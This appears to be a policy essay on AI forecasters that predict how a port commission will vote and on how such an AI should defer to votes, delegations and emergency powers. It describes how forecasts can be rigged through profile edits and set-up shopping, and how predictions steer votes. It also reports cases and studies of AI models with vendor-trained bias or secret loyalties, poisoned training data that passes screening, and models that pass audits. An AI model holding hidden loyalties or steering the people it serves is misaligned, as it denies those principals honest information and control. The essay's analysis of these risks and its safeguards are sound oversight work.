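Each port commissioner controls one vote, but whoever runs the forecaster can affect the predicted votes of all five. If staff act on forecasts, whether by the commission's vote or out of habit, that person gains a power that isn't in the bylaws. At worst, the commission is captured, meaning that someone other than its majority decides what it does, even though its members and voting rules stay the same.

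### Formal and real authority

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). In their model, a boss who has studied the options picks one, and otherwise accepts a subordinate's proposal as long as the two want roughly similar things. If the boss is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

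Suppose the commissioners must approve each forecast before staff act on it, but have time to look into only one in ten. A human adviser who understood half the cases would have real authority over 45% of them (0.9 × 0.5). A forecaster would have real authority over 90%, because it gives an answer every time, even when it has little evidence.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies this distinction to AI that helps organisations make decisions. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off. Park adds that an organisation can change its own prompts and procedures, but not the values that a vendor has trained into a commercial model. Some real authority may therefore pass to the vendor, and some to the employee who sets up the software.

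*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) likewise argues that AI agents shift actual control, but not formal authority, to whoever designs and configures them. This can happen even if the software has no aims of its own.

### Where someone could steer the forecast

A person who wanted a particular forecast could influence it at six points:

- **Records:** The forecaster might read full transcripts, official minutes or summaries that the president has edited. Without the transcript of one long debate about fuel barges, a commissioner may look less worried about fire than they are.
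- **Descriptions of members:** A few lines about a commissioner's priorities can determine how the model applies their old votes to a new subject.
- **Questions:** If the commissioners' preferences form a cycle, the order of the questions decides the result. Asking only about an unconditional permit can also hide the fact that a conditional one would pass.
- **Model and vendor:** Two models with the same files may predict different votes.
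- **Updates:** If a commissioner leaves in January and staff rebuild the forecaster in April, the departed member keeps a predicted vote for three months. New members can change results a great deal, as they did in Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated interest-rate committee.
- **The decision to forecast:** Someone chooses whether a matter goes to the forecaster or to a vote.

That last choice is valuable even to a president who can't change the software. Suppose the president wants approval on every close matter, and the majority would agree on half of them. If every matter goes to a vote, the president wins half the time. If the president can instead act on the forecast when it is favourable and call a vote when it isn't, the president loses only when both the forecast and the majority are against approval. The earlier forecaster predicted 3–2 votes correctly 71% of the time, so with it the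 president would lose on about 35% of close matters and win the other 65%.

Someone who can also change the set-up has more room to influence the forecast. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) tested 252 ways of simulating 85 people's answers to two psychological questionnaires. The set-ups differed in the model, its settings, the personal details it received and whether it answered the questions together or separately. Results varied substantially, and a set-up that did well on one measure often did poorly on another. Cummins then reran part of a published simulation with 66 alternative set-ups. The correlation between the simulated and human patterns of answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

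A researcher could defend any of these choices, which makes shopping for a result hard to detect. Suppose an employee tries five set-ups, each of which predicts 3–2 votes correctly 71% of the time, with independent errors. When the members would refuse a request 3–2, at least one set-up would predict approval about 82% of the time. Real set-ups share many errors, so the true figure would be lower, but the employee would still have some choice of answers.

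The vendor's influence is harder for a port to see. Park gave models 20 business dilemmas. Each had one option that fitted vendors' stated values and one defensible alternative. In one dilemma, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can halt production or continue while monitoring the contamination. Park then added pressure, such as a looming bankruptcy, and checked whether the models switched to the alternative.

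A small Llama model without the vendor's later training switched in 67% of the cases where it had first favoured the value-aligned option, compared with 9% for the version with that training. GPT-5 mini switched in 25% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2%, and neither ever switched on questions of physical safety or honesty. Training also changed how the Llama model ranked five groups affected by a decision. Shareholders came first in 28% of rankings, down from 69%, and customers in 42%, up from 8%.

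A forecaster has to predict a yes vote from a commissioner who would accept the fire risk, even though the port may well want an adviser that is firm about safety. Park asked these fairly small models what a firm should do, not what a particular person would choose, so the results may overstate the problem for forecasting. They still show that a model's answers can reflect priorities that nobody at the port chose.

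### One sentence about one commissioner

Suppose two port commissioners usually support new business and two usually put fire safety first, so the fifth is the median member and decides close votes. According to the minutes, the fifth commissioner backed nine of the last twelve new uses of the port and asked each time how other ports had handled them. The forecaster's file describes this commissioner as "supportive of new business once staff have answered safety questions". An employee changes the description to "reluctant to approve new uses before other ports have tried them".

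Both descriptions fit the minutes reasonably well. Suppose the port forecasts 100 matters that year and predicts that the other four members will split two to two on 20 of them.

| Description of the fifth commissioner | Other four | Fifth | Forecast on all 20 close matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive once staff have answered | 2–2 | Yes | Approve, 3–2 |
| Reluctant before others have tried | 2–2 | No | Refuse, 3–2 |

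The edit reverses every close forecast, although no commissioner has changed position. It changes only 20 of the 500 predicted votes, or 4%, and leaves the other 80 outcomes unchanged.

A check on overall accuracy would barely detect it either. Suppose the real commissioner would have approved 13 of the 20 matters and refused 7. The first description would be wrong 7 times and the second 13 times, a difference of six votes in 500, or about one percentage point. If the port acted on the forecasts, even that difference could not be measured, because none of the 20 matters would reach a vote.

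To get the same 20 refusals from a real commission, the employee would have to persuade the fifth commissioner or help elect someone else. Refusals are also easy to overlook, because a ship that goes to another port leaves nothing at the berth for a commissioner to ask about.

### When commissioners see the forecast

A vote would expose a bad forecast unless the forecast had already influenced the commissioners. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews research on predictions that change what they predict. A prediction can affect events only if it is made public. If a traffic service reports that a road is empty, drivers may fill it, and if a video site expects someone to like a video, it may show that video first and so get them to click on it.

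If *R*(*f*) is the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast *f*, the forecast comes true when *f* = *R*(*f*). Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in the 1950s that at least one such forecast exists if the outcome responds to the forecast continuously, without sudden jumps. There can be more than one. Suppose the fifth commissioner is undecided about a motion on crewless ships and wants to join the winning side. The fifth will vote yes if the forecast is that the motion will pass 3–2, and no if the forecast is that it will fail 3–2. Either forecast would come true, so whoever chooses between them decides the vote.

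*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which predictions change behaviour, the changed behaviour produces new data, and developers retrain the model on that data. At the port, the fifth commissioner's yes enters the minutes, and the next version of the forecaster is trained on it as evidence that this commissioner supports crewless ships. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare the end point of such a cycle to an echo chamber. The model fits the data that its own predictions helped to produce, so the data give no reason to change it, even if a different model would do better.

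A forecaster can therefore become more accurate by getting better at working out what people think, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. Its predictions can also push people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which they call steering and which can happen without anyone intending it. A port that picks its forecaster by comparing forecasts with later votes could end up with the one whose forecasts commissioners follow most.

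Some experimental evidence suggests that people do adapt in this way. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in which a reward depends on what a predictor expected the player to choose. In one, 201 people faced the same choice five times and learned after each round what the AI had predicted. Their behaviour diverged depending on how the AI made its predictions. Even an initially arbitrary prediction could bring about the choice it predicted, which made the AI look more capable than it was.

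Commissioners get no prize for matching a forecast, and they answer to voters, so the effect on them could be much weaker. It could even reverse if a commissioner resents being taken for granted. But the experiment shows why a record of correct public forecasts is weak evidence that a forecaster understands the people it describes.

Statistical checks don't remove this difficulty. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can always find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass demanding calibration tests, but adds that such predictions are not always desirable. In the example of the undecided commissioner, a forecaster that always predicted approval would have a perfect score.

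### Hidden loyalties

Some concerns from research on AI and seizures of power also apply to a port, though the stakes are far smaller. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people who seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this need by doing the others' work. The report identifies three main dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to powerful AI.

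The first danger resembles a port AI that obeys the president. The third could arise if only the president can use the forecaster. Feld and colleagues found that controlling results through the agenda requires knowing every member's preferences. A president with sole access to good forecasts could test dozens of motions on simulated colleagues and bring forward the version that helps the president and passes 3–2. The vote would be real, but the other commissioners would be negotiating with much less information than the president.

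Secret loyalties are the hardest of the three to find. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. A vendor might train a model to favour the vendor's own interests if it had a stake in a decision, for instance because it also sold control systems for crewless ships. This is more plausible than someone going to the trouble of training a model to favour the president of a port.

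A model can become biased without anyone intending it. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that in July 2025 Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended. In a summary of an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, Qureshi writes that Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst if the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Users could not have noticed this from a single answer.

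Checking what goes into a model is not enough to rule out such problems. Two papers from late 2026, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues) and *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues), report experiments on small models which suggest that training data can pass screening and still alter a model's behaviour.

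*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that checking models from different companies against one another offers some protection, because one actor is unlikely to have corrupted every major developer's models. This defence fails if one actor does corrupt them all, or if one company gets so far ahead that no other model can be used to check its models' work.

At a port, comparing vendors can fail in a simpler way. If three models from three vendors all read the edited sentence about the fifth commissioner, they will probably make the same mistake. They may also share errors that nobody planted, as Kohli's panel of nine models did. Comparing vendors helps against a vendor's bias but does little about bias in the port's own files.

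### Don't staff already do this?

Human staff already influence what people think a board wants. A port's executive director tells applicants what "the commission won't accept", a clerk decides which precedents to attach, and the president may direct both of them. Staff do this from memory, and nobody can test how a clerk's hunch would change if one member were described differently. A forecaster can at least log its inputs, versions and answers. A recorded forecast might well be easier to check than an unrecorded guess by staff.

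The objection is strongest when the forecast is only advice. If the director wrongly expects the commissioners to refuse a ship, they can correct the mistake when the request comes before them. If the director acts on the forecast, the commissioners lose that opportunity. A director who decided contested permits by guessing the commissioners' votes would also be overstepping, even if this were customary.

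One person can edit the forecaster's file in a few minutes and affect every later decision, while skewing twenty close decisions through staff would probably take the help of several people. A forecast of "3–2, 71% likely" may also get less scrutiny than a director's remark because it looks like a measurement.

### Safeguards and their limits

If the commission adopts a forecaster, its vote should cover the whole set-up: the records, the descriptions of members, the standard questions, the model version and the date of the next update. Otherwise an employee could change the result without changing the software the commission approved. A majority of three could still choose a set-up that suits it, so the commission might require four votes to adopt or change one. As Park points out, no local vote can change what the vendor built into the model.

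Each commissioner should be able to see and correct their own profile. In the example, the fifth commissioner might have spotted the edit, but its effect is hard to judge from the wording alone. Also showing the predicted votes on a dozen invented permits would help. Invented permits also lower the risk that staff end up privately collecting votes on real ones, which open-meeting laws may forbid.

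A commissioner who can correct their own profile can also manipulate it. They could claim to oppose almost everything to block permits they would find awkward to vote against in public. One answer is to keep both versions of a disputed profile and hold a vote whenever the choice between them would change the outcome.

The minority should have the same access to the forecaster as the president, including the right to try other descriptions and questions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that, in a simple economic model, a monopoly has the most power to steer people through its predictions, and two competitors with interchangeable services have none. Users in that model can switch to a competitor, but minority commissioners can't make staff follow a rival forecast. A second forecast would therefore help mainly if any disagreement between the two sent the matter to a vote.

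Keeping the same model version prevents a vendor's update from changing results unnoticed. But a fixed forecaster goes out of date when a new commissioner arrives, and vendors eventually withdraw old models. Before any change, staff could rerun the past year's close forecasts and tell the commissioners how many reverse. For the edit to the fifth commissioner's file, staff would have reported that all 20 reversed.

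The port should also publish its forecasts and compare them with real votes, but only after the commissioners have voted. It could record each forecast beforehand and keep it sealed until then, so that the forecast can't influence them. It should report the results separately for close votes and for each commissioner. With few close votes a year, a biased forecaster could still pass this check for a long time.

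An outside auditor would be most useful for checking the port's own part of the system. The auditor could see from the logs who edited a profile, when, and which forecasts changed afterwards. The commission should appoint the auditor, because an auditor who reports only to the president could not protect the other members from the president.

Auditing the model itself is much less reliable. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers have built models with loyalties that audits miss if they look only at the model's answers. *AI Integrity*, a report on AI in government by the policy institute IAPS, calls current methods of auditing data and models "significantly underdeveloped". The other safeguards should therefore stay in place even after a clean audit.

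The best protection is probably a rule that any one commissioner can force a vote before staff act. It works even if nobody understands the model or finds out who tampered with it. The Federal Reserve already gives each board member a similar power over staff decisions. Requiring a majority to force a vote would be too weak, because the forecaster might be misrepresenting the member whose support the majority needs.

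A commissioner can use this right only with enough information and time. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which deals with research teams, argues that human approval is meaningful only if the person approving can inspect the evidence, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. At the port, each notice would need to include a description of the matter, the commissioner's own predicted vote and when staff intend to act. The notices should cover refusals as well as approvals.

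The port could keep the number of notices manageable by limiting them to forecasts on new matters and forecasts that one changed vote would reverse. Once a commissioner asked for a vote, staff would have to wait for the result.

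## In what order should an AI consult these sources?

A port commission could give its AI a single rule for matters the commission has never voted on. The rule could be to follow the chair, to rely on staff and existing delegations, to act on a forecast, or to ask the members and wait. Each works well for some matters but fails badly on at least one kind that a port should expect to face.

### Four simple rules

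The best argument for putting the chair first comes from nuclear regulation. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, a study commissioned by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that the agency had no real manager and that its five equal commissioners dealt separately with office directors who ran "independent fiefdoms". President Jimmy Carter argued in a message to Congress, reprinted in the U.S. Code (1980), that the commission as a whole could not handle emergencies quickly or speak to the public with one voice. In *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980*, GAO, Congress's auditor, also favored a stronger chair if the commission survived, to make daily operations more efficient.

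Carter's plan still left policy, rules and case decisions to a majority vote, but most of the NRC opposed it. In *Statement of John F. Ahearne*, the NRC's chairman told Congress that the commission expected "friction and distrust", though he disagreed with some of its positions.

At the port, a chair-first rule would produce fast, clear answers. It would do worst when the president wants to admit the crewless ship and three colleagues don't, because the AI would let it in anyway.

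A busy agency would probably prefer to start with staff and delegations, and so would applicants who want a predictable answer. Carr defended the Nexstar waiver on much the same basis. Starting there works well for the thousands of permits the commission has already covered in general terms. It works worst for a new question that resembles an old one, because staff may fail to refer it to the commission.

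No one clearly advocates acting on a forecast of what a board would decide. Noothigattu and colleagues tried virtual democracy on the choices of driverless cars, and Elhauge wanted judges to estimate a legislature's preferences only when a statute remained unclear. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes roles should be loyal to their principals only within the law, and it considers letting an AI that is unsure of the law follow its prediction of how a court would rule.

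O'Keefe and colleagues see problems with this, since many rules that bind officials never reach a court. The prediction would also have to exclude improper influence, so that an AI couldn't treat an act as lawful because it expected to hide the evidence. Their proposal uses prediction to find the limits on what a principal may order, while a forecast-first rule would use prediction in place of the principal's order. Such a rule would be quick, and it might match the majority's views more closely than a chair who is often outvoted would. It would do worst when a divided commission with new members faces a new subject.

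Members who expect to be outvoted have good reason to want the AI to ask the commission or wait for it to meet, because a meeting gives them a chance to change a colleague's mind. Gomez's objection to the Nexstar waiver and Easterbrook's arguments about legislatures both support this rule. It protects the commission's authority, but it would leave the port unable to act in a sudden storm, or for months if the commission lost its quorum.

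### A recommended order

A board's power to act comes from its votes and from the law, so an AI should consult those first. The AI should turn to the chair, staff and forecasts mainly to help get the next vote. The order below applies rules made for human agents to an AI, and it still needs testing.

1. Look for a vote, rule or law that settles the matter. It must still be in force, and the AI must be able to quote the words it relies on.
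2. Look for a delegation that clearly covers the matter. The request must meet every written condition, and no member could reasonably call the question new.
3. Otherwise, ask the members by the fastest lawful procedure that can finish before the deadline.
4. Meanwhile, take only steps that someone already has authority to take, that the members can cheaply reverse, and that nobody outside could mistake for approval.
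5. If serious harm would come before the members could answer, alert whoever holds emergency power under a vote or a law. The AI may use such power itself only if the grant covers it.

The AI has to check the deadline before anything else, because an emergency leaves no time to work through the steps in turn.

An AI that is in doubt at the second step should go to the third. Under Carter's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980), the NRC's members decide by majority vote, "in an area of doubt", whether a matter belongs to the commission's policy, rulemaking or case-deciding functions. An AI unsure whether a delegation covers crewless ships can likewise ask the port's commissioners whether the matter is theirs to decide.

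The fourth step depends on how easily the members could undo an act. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a design proposal from Google DeepMind, contrasts drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending it, which is not. It proposes giving agents standing permission for routine, low-stakes work. For high-stakes work, an agent would get a narrow permission that lasts only for the task, with human approval where appropriate.

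A port could let the AI draft any permit but build its permit system so that it doesn't issue one on a matter the commission has never voted on until the clerk enters the commission's vote. An insistent president then couldn't get the permit by persuading the AI.

Building the check in beforehand matters more for a public body. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that software doesn't fear prison or a lawsuit the way an official might. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that few participants at a 2025 workshop on their proposal disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than its human officials.

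O'Keefe and colleagues focus on core constitutional and criminal law, and think that requiring AI agents to obey every law may be too burdensome. Applying their idea to a port's bylaws therefore extends it, but only modestly, because the AI would need to enforce just the few rules about who may decide what.

### What forecasts are still good for

Under this order a forecast never authorises an act, but it can help the members reach a decision in four ways:

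- **Ordering the agenda.** Matters likely to divide the commissioners can come early, with more time. Matters likely to pass unanimously can go on the consent agenda. The forecast shouldn't set the order of votes on rival versions of one motion, since that order can decide the result.
- **Drafting alternatives.** If a permit seems likely to fail over fire risk, staff can prepare a version with a tug or a different berth. The AI should predict how members would vote with all the facts, so that it doesn't favour wording that passes only because nobody notices a clause.
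- **Warning that a matter is contested.** The meeting papers can say that fire safety is likely to be the main disagreement. They shouldn't list predicted votes, which could influence the real ones.
- **Choosing whom to alert.** The AI might call the fire service, or ask a travelling commissioner whether they can attend a meeting that could end in a tie. All commissioners should still get the same notice.

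To stay within open-meetings laws, the forecaster should work from public records and not from commissioners' private conversations with the AI.

A forecast of a close vote is a reason to ask the board. Such forecasts are the least reliable, and a single commissioner who learns something new can reverse the result. Members who disagree also have more to gain from a discussion. If the forecast is 5–0, the meeting will probably be short, but the AI still needs a vote.

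Limiting forecasts to these uses also makes tampering less rewarding. An employee who rewrote a commissioner's profile could suppress a useful warning or waste meeting time, but couldn't get a permit issued.

### Four cases at the port

Suppose a container ship with a full crew needs a routine permit to berth for two days. The commission has delegated short stays to the executive director and has voted to let software issue permits that meet every written condition. This request meets them all, so the AI issues the permit in seconds, without asking the president or running a forecast.

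The AI finds no vote on crewless ships and no delegation that clearly covers them, so it refers the request to the commissioners, who meet on Wednesday. Meanwhile, it reserves the berth under its existing authority over the calendar and tells the ship's owner in writing that the reservation isn't an approval.

Suppose on Monday the forecaster also predicts a split over the fuel barge. The AI asks the harbour master whether a second berth would be safer and adds the answer to the public papers. All the commissioners can then consider the second berth before the meeting.

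At 4:00 p.m. the weather service warns that winds could tear the fuel barge from its moorings by 10:00 tonight. The only sheltered berth is at a pier where the commission has never considered whether to allow fuel. Even if the law allowed an emergency meeting on an hour's notice, three commissioners might not get there before the tugs had to leave.

The commission has voted to let the harbour master move any vessel when life or property is in immediate danger. The AI calls the harbour master with the wind forecast and a list of available tugs. The harbour master orders the move, and the AI books the tugs.

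The NRC's arrangement is a good model for such a power. The chair may act for the commission in an emergency at a particular licensed facility, but must follow the commission's policy guidelines, keep the other members informed as far as conditions allow, and report fully afterwards. A later law requires the chair to notify the other members within a day and explain why the emergency powers were needed, according to FindLaw's *Notification and reports by Chairman*. At the port, the harbour master's power would end with the storm, and he or she would need a vote to keep the barge at the new pier all winter.

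If the commission had never granted such a power, the AI should still alert the harbour master, the fire service and every commissioner. Agency law might protect an employee who moved the barge because the commissioners couldn't be reached. An AI shouldn't assume that this protection covers its own decisions, so the commission has good reason to vote on emergency powers before it starts using an AI.

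**Three vacant seats.** Suppose three of the five commissioners leave and the port needs three for a quorum. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity and gas, faced the same numbers in February 2017. While it still had three members, it voted to give its staff more authority. The terms appear in FERC's *Agency Operations in the Absence of a Quorum* (2017):

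- Staff could let companies' new rates take effect, subject to refunds and to a later order from the commission.
- They could approve settlements and certain waivers if nobody contested them.
- They could extend deadlines where a statute allowed it.
- They could not rule on requests for rehearing, which had to wait for the commissioners.
- The extra authority would end no more than 14 days after the quorum returned.

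According to FERC, the quorum returned on August 10 and the delegation ended on August 24. FERC had made a similar delegation in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Loss of Quorum at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2017). Even under the later delegation, big projects close to approval would have to wait, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. Lawyers also worried that someone might challenge staff orders as invalid, which made it harder to give lenders the assurances they wanted, according to JD Supra's *The Validity of Substantive Delegation Orders by FERC Staff*.

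A port that expects to lose its quorum should hold a similar vote while it still can. Otherwise, the AI can handle only routine permits, and it should tell the crewless ship's owner immediately that nobody can approve the visit, even if both remaining commissioners favour it.

### What the AI records and reports

A permit system usually records the permits it issues but may keep no record of requests that expired while waiting. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Dias Ferreira (2026) argues that an agent has to choose between acting, asking, monitoring, deferring and refraining, and that both its actions and its restraint should be traceable. The paper is theoretical, but a commission needs a record of restraint to find out what its AI has held back.

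| Case | What settles it | What the AI records | What every commissioner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine permit | The delegation to the director | The clause it relied on, the ship's details and the employee responsible | A line in the daily list |
| Crewless ship | Wednesday's vote | The votes and delegations it checked, its reasons for holding the permit, and any temporary steps | On Monday, the question, the deadline and what happens without a vote; on Wednesday, the result |
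| Storm | The harbour master's emergency power | The wind forecast, the power used, and each order with its time | A message as soon as the harbour master gives the order, and a full report after the storm |
| Three vacant seats | Nothing, until the quorum returns | Each request it is holding, its deadline and the likely cost of delay | A weekly list, which new commissioners also get on their first day |

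The notices should go to all the members at once, not through the president. The NRC's governing statute, published by GovInfo, gives each commissioner equal responsibility and full access to information about their duties. Equal access also makes it harder for a president to keep a request from the other members.

Most notices can wait for the daily list. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who get too many approval requests start granting them without proper checks.

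### Does this order reward delay?

The main objection to this order is that it makes waiting the default on anything new. If the president is slow to call a meeting, the crewless ship will go elsewhere, even if three commissioners would have admitted it. That benefits a rival port and the commissioners who would have lost the vote.

Delay can also favour the applicant. If FERC's staff had lacked the power to act in 2017, companies' new rates would have taken effect automatically. Customers would have had no right to refunds, and opponents could not have appealed. Who gains from delay depends on what happens by law when nobody decides, so the AI should state that default in its notice.

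Some inaction is illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of American prison officials, who may not withhold treatment in deliberate indifference to a prisoner's serious medical needs. An AI working for a prison board couldn't hold back urgently needed medicine just because the board had never voted on it. The legal duty would settle the matter at the first step.

A rough calculation shows when the objection becomes serious. Suppose the port receives 30 requests a year on matters its commissioners have never voted on, and a majority would approve 20 of them. If a tenth of the requests expire before the commissioners can vote, about two that would have been approved will fail. A forecaster that is right 82% of the time would get five or six of the 30 wrong, so waiting produces fewer wrong results unless more than about 27% of the requests expire.

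Even then, admitting a ship by mistake may be harder to undo than letting a request expire, because some owners could apply again, while the ship might have unloaded and left. Acting on the forecasts also wouldn't give the permits any authority. A commission that misses so many deadlines should meet more often or delegate more.

It can also vote in advance on what happens if it doesn't meet in time. For example, the commissioners could allow a small crewless ship one night at a remote berth, with a tug alongside, if they haven't met within 72 hours. The AI would then be carrying out their decision when it issued the permit.

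A president who delays on purpose is harder to deal with. If the bylaws let a majority call a meeting, notifying every commissioner helps them use that right. Carter's plan also lets any NRC employee go directly to any commissioner about a critical safety problem that nobody is properly addressing. A port could give its AI the same permission. Publishing a quarterly list of expired requests, with the reason each didn't get a vote, would show whether delay kept helping the same people.

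O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection to their proposal, that strict requirements could slow a government's adoption of AI and make it less capable. They are optimistic about solving this, but say the design work remains to be done. Lawfare adds that developers have to avoid refusing too much as well as too little, and that their success may affect whether people accept the limits as legitimate.

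Even a commission that met promptly would have some bias towards the status quo, because tied motions fail. The recommended order adds to that bias only when a majority wants to act but can't vote in time.
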